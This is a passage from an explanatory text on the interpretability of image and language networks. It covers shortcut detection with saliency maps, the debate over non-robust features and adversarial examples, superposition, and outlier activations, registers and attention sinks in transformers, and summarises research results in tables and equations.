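The maps were less useful for correcting the problem. Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the regions associated with the shortcut, then measured accuracy for the group on which the network did worst. In photographs of faces, where gender had been a shortcut for hair colour, ResNet-50's accuracy for this group rose from 21% to 75%. In the chest X-rays it rose only from 26% to 30%, and with another network it fell slightly. They suggest this is because the fluid isn't always in the same place. They also think the cues for sex are spread across the X-ray, perhaps partly through the shadow of breast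 tissue.

### When a coarse map is enough for an audit

One defence of smoothed maps is that auditors only need to know whether a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image. This defence works well for shortcuts like the horse tag, which is separate from the object, larger than the blur and familiar enough for people to recognise. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) supports it. Adding up the scores within meaningful regions of each image exposed shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy, so ordinary performance tests could miss them.

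A smaller marker may also be detectable. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on pictures of cars with a 5-by-5-pixel white square in the corner. For images without the square, the book recommends Grad-CAM over a pixel-level map because the classifier still responds to that corner and averaging removes the speckle around it. This is only one classroom example, and the marker was always in the same position.

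The defence is weaker when the shortcut lies on the object. If all the training photographs of tabbies came from a camera that left a faint pattern in the fur, a coarse map would mark the cat and the auditor would miss the shortcut. The defence is weaker still for cues spread over the whole image. Achara and colleagues detected one such cue with coarse maps, but they had to name the suspected attribute in advance, train two more networks and use images in which the same body parts were in roughly the same positions. Someone looking at a single patient's map has none of these advantages.

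Looking at more maps helps only to some extent. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that maps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical classifiers, but that experts must review large sets of maps by hand. SpRAy automates part of this work, but Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that it works poorly when features are complex or when very few images lack the usual link between shortcut and label.

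For small markers, auditors could also examine what the blur removed. The single pixel from the earlier example has a value of 0.994 in the removed part, though it may be hard to find among the speckle. Averaging the removed parts of 400 images would reduce speckle that varies independently between images by a factor of 20, while a marker in a fixed position would keep its full value. It would also preserve a fixed pattern of alternating signs, but it wouldn't help with a marker that moves between images.

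A shortcut such as scanner strength needs a different kind of test, on images where the cue no longer predicts the label. Won and colleagues could see without maps that their classifier had failed, because its accuracy on such images was close to chance. They couldn't have identified the cue from that accuracy alone, but they knew what it was because they had planted it.

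## Non-robust features

Won and colleagues planted the scanner cue themselves, but classifiers also learn invisible cues from ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these cues are non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on normal images but that a tiny, chosen change can reverse. They also claim that some methods for making explanations readable, including SmoothGrad, "actually hide features" that are predictive for standard models.

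Their theory grew out of research on adversarial examples, images altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network mislabels them. Buckner mentions a well-known image of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" after such a change. Ilyas and colleagues trace these errors to real regularities in the data, whereas researchers had tended to treat them as flaws caused by overfitting or by the large number of dimensions in an image.

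### What makes a feature non-robust

A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two labels, $y = +1$ for cats and $y = -1$ for dogs, and that we scale every feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

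It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a broad measurement of the photograph averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint pixel pattern averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.71. If an adversary can shift either one by 0.2, the usefulness of the broad measurement falls to 0.57 and that of the faint pattern to −0.71, so the faint pattern now points to the wrong animal. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor the broad measurement.

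Nakkiran (2019) calls this definition vacuous in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. For any robust feature, we can invent a function that gives the same values on real images but changes wildly between them, so by this definition every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition doesn't fully capture what they mean, so the case for their theory depends on their experiments.

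### Two altered versions of CIFAR-10

The first experiment removes non-robust features from the training images. Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained to label images correctly even when an attacker has altered them. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took an unrelated training image and adjusted it until the network's second-to-last layer responded to both images in the same way. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. The unrelated image's own features don't predict that label, so the features that do are mainly those the adversarially trained network uses.

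They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the normal test images and on attacked versions of them:

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
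| Ordinary, robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

We treat each image as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and measure the size of an attack as the length of the change to that list. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by a little over two of the 256 grey levels.

Changing only the training images thus made an ordinarily trained network much harder to fool. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on images of this kind were less robust to a stronger attack, which could alter every colour value by up to four grey levels. One such network was only 12.37% accurate in a test with this attack.

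The second experiment trains a network on labels that look wrong. Ilyas and colleagues altered each image by at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every cat was labelled "deer".

A new network trained on the random version was 63.3% accurate on normal, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing. One trained on the shifted labels was 43.7% accurate. The second result is more striking because a network that had learned what people see in the training pictures would call a normal cat a deer. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information about real cats.

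Some of that information may not have come from non-robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that faint robust cues in the altered images could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. This explanation fits the shifted labels less well, because the obvious cues there point to the wrong class. Buckner describes another objection, by Wallace, that the alterations passed on knowledge the first network had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but replied that only non-robust features could have carried it.

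### From features to speckle

These experiments don't involve explanation maps. To get from them to the claim about smoothing, we need an argument like this:

1. Ordinary networks use non-robust features.
2. Those features appear as speckle in the raw gradient.
3. Smoothing removes the speckle.
4. Smoothing therefore hides part of what the network computes.

The experiments support the first premise well. The link between the features and the speckle is much less certain.

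There are good reasons to expect some link. The usual attack takes repeated small steps along the gradient. When Li and colleagues started from random noise and built images from an ordinary network's features, the results looked like noise. Non-robust features should also be prominent in the gradient. In the example with two measurements, the best linear classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so the weight is 1 for the broad measurement and $0.1/0.01 = 10$ for the faint pattern. The gradient is therefore ten times larger along the faint pattern, although the two are equally informative.

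But speckle also has causes unrelated to predictive patterns, such as the sharp corners of ReLUs, pooling layers, and the uninformative squares of random pixels that Kim and colleagues added to training images. Speckle in a map is therefore not evidence of a non-robust feature.

Non-robust features don't have to look like speckle. Nakkiran suggests that the gradient for turning a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. If a tint too faint to notice is enough to reverse this cue, the cue is non-robust. It would still survive a blur, because the tint is broad and even.

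Whether smoothing removes a non-robust feature also depends on the method. A blur removes any fine pattern from the map, but SmoothGrad removes only responses that fluctuate between noisy copies of the input, and the response to a non-robust feature may not fluctuate. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate their theory with a linear classifier that separates two normally distributed groups of data. Its gradient is the same at every input, so SmoothGrad would leave it unchanged, including the parts that reflect non-robust features.

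A trained network is more complicated. Smoothing with 10% noise should mostly preserve a slope that stays steady for the whole length of a 0.5 attack. But the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, eleven times as far as the attack, and this may switch enough ReLUs on or off to change the slope. The claim about hidden features is therefore more convincing for blurs than for SmoothGrad, the method that Ilyas and colleagues cite.

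### Stepping along the removed part

We can't tell whether the fine part of a gradient that a filter removes contains a useful feature just by changing the image along the raw and filtered gradients and measuring how far the output moves. For very small steps of equal length, the raw gradient always changes the output most, by definition. If a filter cleanly removes a fine part $r$ that makes up three quarters of the raw gradient's squared length, a step along what remains has half the effect of an equally long step along the raw gradient, whether or not $r$ contains a useful feature.

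Longer steps are more informative, such as those of length 0.5, the attack size used in the CIFAR-10 experiments. At that length, a step along either gradient could change the output more. We could also check whether a step along $r$ alone changes the output of a second network trained on the same task. If it does, $r$ includes something the two networks share.

A stricter test would repeat the experiment with shifted labels, but alter each image only along the part of the gradient that smoothing removes. If a new network trained on those images learned to recognise cats in unaltered images, the removed part would have to contain information about cats. Muzellec and colleagues' prediction test can't show whether it does, because it didn't isolate changes along that part.

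### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that an adversarial example need not contain any such information. The method attacks one network while preserving the predictions of ten others that have the same design but different random starting weights. Each step combines two directions, one that pushes the target network towards the wrong class and one that keeps the others on the right class. This should cancel whatever the networks have in common and leave only what is specific to the target.

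In the results below, each attack could change the image by up to 2.5, five times the size that Ilyas and colleagues allowed. The last two columns are for a new network trained on the altered images with shifted labels:

| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

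The new network learned something about the true classes from the usual attack's images, but from Nakkiran's it learned almost only what people would see in the pictures, that birds are labeled "cat" and cats are labeled "deer".

Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could do this task perfectly even if an adversary changed every pixel by almost half the distance between black and white. Changes about a ninetieth as large flipped the trained network's answer on nearly every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so the sensitivity came from memorising the wrong labels.

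Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. The two positions are compatible, and the raw gradient may well be a mixture. Nakkiran describes the gradient as a "feature component", along which real images vary, plus a "random component" that leads away from real images.

If smoothing removes mainly the random component, it doesn't hide anything predictive. It still hides computation, since an attack based on the target network's quirks fooled that network 99.3% of the time. Whether this matters depends on what the map is for, as in Ye and Farnia's comparison of debugging and science.

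### Useful for only one kind of training

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a network that learns from labels, but doubt that these are real features of the images. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features. Their training methods included matching altered copies of the same image, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got after training on normal images.

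On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they shared a design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts specific to one training method.

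This weakens the idea that the removed part reveals something important about cats, but not the claim that smoothing hides computation, because most of the classifiers people want to explain learned from labels. A shortcut that works only for such classifiers is still a reason for their predictions, just as the photographer's tag was a reason for the label "horse".

### Interference between overlapping features

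Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another.

Suppose a network has only two internal units and receives four numbers, which measure the evidence for "cat", "car", "dog" and "boat". One unit stores the cat evidence minus the car evidence, and the other stores the dog evidence minus the boat evidence. The first unit's value is the score for "cat", and its negative is the score for "car". The scores for "dog" and "boat" come from the second unit in the same way. This works well as long as images rarely contain both a cat and a car.

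| Evidence (cat, dog, car, boat) | Cat score | Dog score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | cat |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | dog |

Adding a little evidence for a car changes the label from cat to dog, although the evidence for a cat is still the strongest. The gradient of the cat score is $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, where the −1 comes from cats and cars sharing a unit. The −1 is a correct derivative, and the evidence for a car is a real feature of images, but its effect on the choice between cat and dog is a side effect of how the model stores features. A map that left out the car evidence would be a fair explanation of the first image, which contains none, but it would not explain the second, where that evidence changed the label.

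In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied a larger version, in which a network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. They controlled superposition by changing how often the features occurred, since the network packs in more features when each one is rarer. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

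They then studied ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few learned components plus an error. The error was smaller for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active components from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. A one-step attack raised it only to 128.

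The evidence from ResNet18 is indirect. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed, so they can't estimate how much of the vulnerability superposition causes. But their account can also explain why training on mislabelled images works. If an attack on "cat" activates a combination of real features that overlap with "cat", a new network can learn from that combination. The part of a map that smoothing removes could then be both feature and interference.

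Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, connect interference to the gradient more exactly. In a linear network, suppose that a matrix $W_e$ compresses the input $x$, and that vectors $w_j$ and $w_k$ read the scores for classes $j$ and $k$ from the compressed version. The best small attack that changes the label from $j$ to $k$ is

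$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

This is also the raw gradient of the difference between the two scores. For an input that is evidence for a third class, its value depends on how much that class overlaps with $j$ and $k$. Attacks found by repeated small steps pointed in almost this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, a thousand attempts produced no adversarial examples.

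Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. An attack that turned a truck into a car also raised or lowered the scores for horse and ship, partly as expected from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual effects on other classes was 0.89 when they squeezed the last layer into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten. The squeezed networks were much less accurate, at 58.7% against 89.3%. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

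Their results also make it harder to interpret a test of the removed part on a second network. In their small linear networks, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, but 98% when strong correlations in the data forced every network to arrange its features alike. So if a step along the removed part changes both networks' outputs, the networks may share a feature or just the same interference.

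Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, cast doubt on a simple link between robustness and superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate each component's share $p_i$ of the network's total activation, and then calculated the number of effective features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four components with equal shares count as four features. If one has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2 features. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

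If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower the number of effective features. It lowered the number for difficult tasks and small networks, by up to 60% with ten classes, but raised it for easy tasks and large networks, up to twofold with two classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while some deep layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues caution that the measure depends on the quality of the autoencoder and works better for comparing networks than for counting features. Still, we can't assume that a network with a cleaner gradient has less superposition.

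### Neither signal nor noise

Buckner argues that the dispute over whether non-robust features are real patterns or noise overlooks a third possibility, that some of them are artefacts, meaning systematic patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn has changed. Someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the same shift to measure speed, as weather forecasters do with approaching storms.

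Buckner's other example is closer to what a network does. If we approximate a sudden step in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the step. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the step is but gets the signal's height there wrong. Similarly, a non-robust feature could predict the label but mislead anyone who took it for a property of cats.

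On this view, we should find out where such patterns come from before we discard them or rely on them. Researchers traced the checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to the design of the networks that made them, and could then reduce them. But these artefacts arise in the network's processing, before anyone draws a map. A map that aims to show what the network computes should include them, even if a scientist studying the photographs would be right to filter them out.

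### Why adversarial training gives cleaner gradients

Unlike smoothing, which changes only the map, adversarial training changes the network itself. The raw gradients of adversarially trained networks usually look much cleaner.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with their two clouds of data. An ordinary linear classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. With adversarial training, they prove that the classifier learns the same means but behaves as if the variances were larger. For a measurement with variance $\sigma^2$, the new value is

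$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the permitted attack gets larger. The added amount matters little for a measurement that already varies a lot, but a great deal for one whose usefulness depends on its tiny variance.

Here is what happens to the broad measurement and the faint pattern from the earlier example with $\lambda = 10$. The angle is between the gradient and the line from the average dog to the average cat. The attack in the last column has size 0.2 and may alter both measurements:

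| Training | Weight on broad measurement | Weight on faint pattern | Angle | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 | 79° | 92% | 50% |
| Adversarial | 0.84 | 0.73 | 35° | 86% | 79% |

After adversarial training, the gradient points much more closely along the direction from a typical dog to a typical cat, a difference people can recognise. Accuracy falls by six points because the classifier makes less use of a faint but informative pattern. If that pattern is also fine-grained, the map will have less speckle, but the theorem doesn't cover what the pattern looks like.

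Bhusal and colleagues, whose network with an internal blur earned more trust from students, approach the question through curvature. For a network with one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, they prove that the raw gradient changes between two nearby images $x$ and $x'$ by at most

$$\max|H''| \cdot \lVert w\rVert^2 \cdot \lVert x' - x\rVert$$

Smaller weights and a gentler activation function $H$ therefore make the map more stable. The bound doesn't cover ordinary ReLUs, which have no second derivative at their corner, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

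They measured how concentrated each map was, with a score that is 0 if all pixels have equal values and close to 1 if a few pixels dominate. They also measured instability, meaning how much a map changes relative to the change in the network's output. These are the results for raw gradients:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with internal blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, concentration | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
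| CIFAR-10, instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette, concentration | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated but less stable by this measure. The internal blur restored some of the lost stability. On ImageNette, however, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, training hardly affected concentration and hardly made the network robust. Accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6% to 12.2%, compared with 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10. Two datasets can't establish a pattern, but this is what we would expect if cleaner maps came from relying less on non-robust features.

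Some students described the maps from adversarial training without the blur as "sharper but incomplete". When shown all three maps side by side, 58% found the one from the network with the blur easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from adversarial training alone, and 15% chose the one from the ordinary network.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful. Smoothing an ordinary network's map doesn't remove those features from the network, and an attacker can still use them. Adversarial training can make the network rely on them less, so a map with less speckle may then be accurate, but only about the retrained network. On ImageNette, using the retrained network for predictions would have lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%.

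## Outlier activations in transformers

Activation maps can look noisy too. In many vision transformers, a few image patches, often in plain background, have activations about ten times larger than the rest. Researchers have removed these outliers from the maps in several ways and have also changed them inside the network. Those changes to the network give us better evidence about the outliers' role than we have for most of the speckle in gradients.

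### Patches, tokens and attention

A typical vision transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14. It turns each patch into a token, a list of several hundred numbers, and adds a position embedding, a second list that encodes the patch's location in the photograph. It also has a class token, which starts out the same for every photograph and gradually collects the information needed to predict a label.

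Tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes three shorter lists from each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, it compares that token's query with every token's key, converts the results into positive weights $a_i$ that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the values $v_i$:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

A small network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it, so a very large number can persist through many layers.

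People usually draw either a norm map or an attention map. A norm map shows the length of each patch's token vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An attention map shows the class token's attention weight on each patch.

### Bright spots on an empty wall

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet et al. (2023) examined DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on photographs without labels. In its largest version, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. The outliers tended to appear on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

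To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict various facts from a single token:

| What the probe predicts | Normal patch | Outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the photograph (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the photograph (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |
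| ImageNet label (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The outliers held less information about their own patch and usually much more about the whole image, although the difference was small for ImageNet labels. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot on a bare wall behind the tabby accurately shows the network's activity, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had found something on the wall.

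Probes can't show that a network uses the information they detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) makes this point using vision transformers that count objects, in which the tokens that contain the count are not always the ones that affect the answer.

### Filtering, retraining and moving

One response is to filter the finished map. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, split the network's output for an image $x$ into three terms:

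$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(\text{position}) + h(x, \text{position})$$

To separate $f$, $g$ and $h$, the researchers run the network on many crops of the same photograph. A cat's ear appears at a different grid position in each crop, and its features should move with it, so they belong to $f$. Patterns that stay at the same grid position regardless of the crop's content belong to $g$. The remainder, $h$, depends on both content and position. The filtered map keeps only $f$. Because this method requires a separate calculation for each photograph, the researchers also trained a small add-on on 10,000 examples to predict the filtered map directly.

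Filtering improved the maps for several tasks. With a medium-sized DINOv2, an algorithm that uses no labels located an object in 58.0% of photographs, up from 30.8%. Scores for outlining objects improved in all six networks, but depth estimates got slightly worse in one.

The filter doesn't target exactly the same outliers. Yang and colleagues found artifacts even in small networks without extreme norms, and similar patterns appeared when they replaced the photograph with zeros. A DINOv2 trained without position embeddings had no artifacts. They conclude that position embeddings are the main cause, whereas the outliers in the largest DINOv2 also depend on which patches are redundant.

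Darcet and colleagues instead retrained the networks with a few extra tokens, called registers. These correspond to no part of the image, and the network discards them at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and the registers took over their role. A probe identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy from a register and 73.3% from an outlier patch in a network without registers. The success rate for locating objects without labels rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

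Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation. In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduce it by training a copy with registers to imitate the original. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoid training altogether. They found that fewer than ten units in one layer of OpenCLIP were consistently very active at the outliers. While the network runs, they copy each of these units' highest activation into an added token and set the unit's activations everywhere else to zero. The outliers then form in the added token instead of in the image. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, and DINOv2 located objects in 53.8% of photographs, up from 32.2%.

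Setting the units to zero without moving the activations reduced accuracy to 55.6%. The outliers are therefore part of how the network works, even though the background patches where they appear may be unrelated to the label.

| Response | Network that makes the prediction | Where the large values are |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the finished map | Unchanged | In the patches, but missing from the map |
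| Retrain with registers | A new network | In the registers |
| Move them at run time | Original weights, edited activations | In an added token |

Of the three methods, only filtering leaves the original computation unchanged, but it hides the trace of that computation. Moving the outliers preserves the network's overall accuracy, though individual predictions may change. Retraining preserves the kind of computation, but the resulting map is of a different network, as with adversarial training.

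Jiang, Dravid and colleagues also tested an attack that fools CLIP, the network OpenCLIP is modelled on, by writing a wrong label on an object. Moving the outliers onto the written words cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as painting over the words did. So when a patch becomes an outlier, the network loses most of what was in it. This is a problem for filtering, because a filter that reconstructs the patch from other crops may show a piece of wall that the network had already overwritten.

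### When a clean map is enough

Hiding the outliers does no harm if we want to outline the cat or estimate its distance from the camera, because we can check the result against the photograph. It matters more if we want to know which patches led to the label. *DEX-AR* (2026) points out that outliers can cause attention-based explanations to mark the background. But hiding them doesn't guarantee that the remaining patches explain the output.

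Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this on DINOv2 networks with registers. They divided the last attention step into the contributions of the patches and the registers:

$$o = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

In the two smaller networks, the patches alone gave almost the same representation as the patches and registers together. In the largest, the registers contributed most of it. For one photograph with a clean attention map, the patches' contribution was almost unrelated to the full representation, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. Lappe and Giese say that not every image gives such an extreme result, but a map that shows only the patches can look convincing while leaving out most of what reached the class token. Printing the registers' share of the attention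 beside the map would at least alert readers to this omission. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also notes that registers can move this concentration of attention without eliminating it.

### Four numbers in a language model

Language models, whose tokens are words or parts of words instead of patches, have similar outliers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that at most four of roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B were enormous. The largest was about 2,000, or 10,000 times the median. These outliers always appeared in the same two positions of a token's list of activations, and only at the first word and the first full stop or line break.

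Sun and colleagues changed only these values, in the layer where they first appeared. They then measured accuracy on five sets of questions, and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that the model is choosing between:

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
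| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the outlier activations to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but replacing them with averages computed from other texts made almost no difference. The model depends on these activations being large, but they carry almost no information about the input text.

A value can matter in this way because attention weights have to add up to one. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token, which contributes little, and 0.1 to each of two later words. If the first token's weight falls to zero, each of the two words gets 0.5, and its contribution becomes five times larger. A constant value of the right size prevents this. Researchers call a token that absorbs attention like this an attention sink.

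Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each attention unit in GPT-2, a small model, an extra key and value that were learned but didn't depend on the text. The model performed as well as before and no longer developed massive activations.

The damage from zeroing massive activations varies a lot between models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found that zeroing raised perplexity from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B and from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Replacing the activations with their average left perplexity unchanged in all three. The researchers found no reliable way to predict which models would fail under zeroing.

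An activation can matter to engineers even if it is constant. Owen and colleagues describe how massive activations in Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, beyond the range of a common 16-bit number format, and turned into infinities. A map that smoothed these activations away would have hidden the cause of the overflow.

### Do registers carry information about the image?

The same comparison works for registers. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced the registers after every layer and measured how well a linear classifier could still predict ImageNet labels from the class token:

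| Registers replaced with | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unchanged) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Their averages | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Random noise of similar size | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other photographs | 67.8% | 62.0% |

Replacing the registers did damage only when the replacements were zeros, which are unlike anything the later layers received in training. Deleting pixels from a photograph causes the same problem. Replacing the class token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 labels. The class token has to carry information about the particular photograph, but for these tasks the registers only need typical values.

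Other experiments had similar results. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues set OpenCLIP's outlier-producing units to zero and added a constant key and value to each attention unit, which brought accuracy back from 55.6% to 71.3%. When Sun and colleagues fixed all of DINOv2's registers at their average values, the largest version's accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

This seems to contradict the finding that registers dominate the last attention step in the same version. Lappe and Giese argue that registers only seem to be the same for every image. The largest register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few huge numbers can hide differences in the smaller ones. For example, if a register is $(1000, 1)$ for cats and $(1000, -1)$ for dogs, the cosine similarity is 0.999998, yet the second number distinguishes the animals perfectly. The network rescales each token before attention,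 which shrinks the huge numbers and lets later steps use the small ones.

Both findings can be true if the registers carry information that the network can also get elsewhere. For example, the class token keeps information it collected in earlier layers. Lappe and Giese changed only the last attention step and left out this earlier information when they compared patches with registers. Sun and colleagues replaced the registers at every layer and measured the final accuracy. The registers may therefore help explain how the intact network reached its answer, even though it could have reached the same answer without their image-specific content.

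Such backups complicate any test by removal. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when researchers masked the largest tokens in a vision transformer, other tokens took over their role. Parodi and colleagues also tested only small and medium-sized networks on standard tasks, and they caution that other tasks may need the registers' exact content. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) found that registers hold useful information that the class token doesn't. *Acting Through Registers* (2026), which studies robot-control networks, says its evidence doesn't fully establish what the registers encode.

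In transformers that generate images, *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) identifies massive activations as the main carriers of information about the picture's content. We therefore can't assume that every massive activation is a constant. Someone who replaced these activations with averages, relying on the results for language models, could erase that content.

### What the large values do

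*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how massive activations form in language models. A few early layers strongly amplify any token whose vector points in a particular direction, and the large values persist through later layers. Rescaling then gives these tokens almost the same vector whatever the text, so their keys are nearly constant and attract attention.

But attention sinks don't always depend on massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a change to training that suppressed the massive activations but not the sinks. The constancy isn't necessarily ideal, either. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that making these tokens less uniform improved performance on several tasks.

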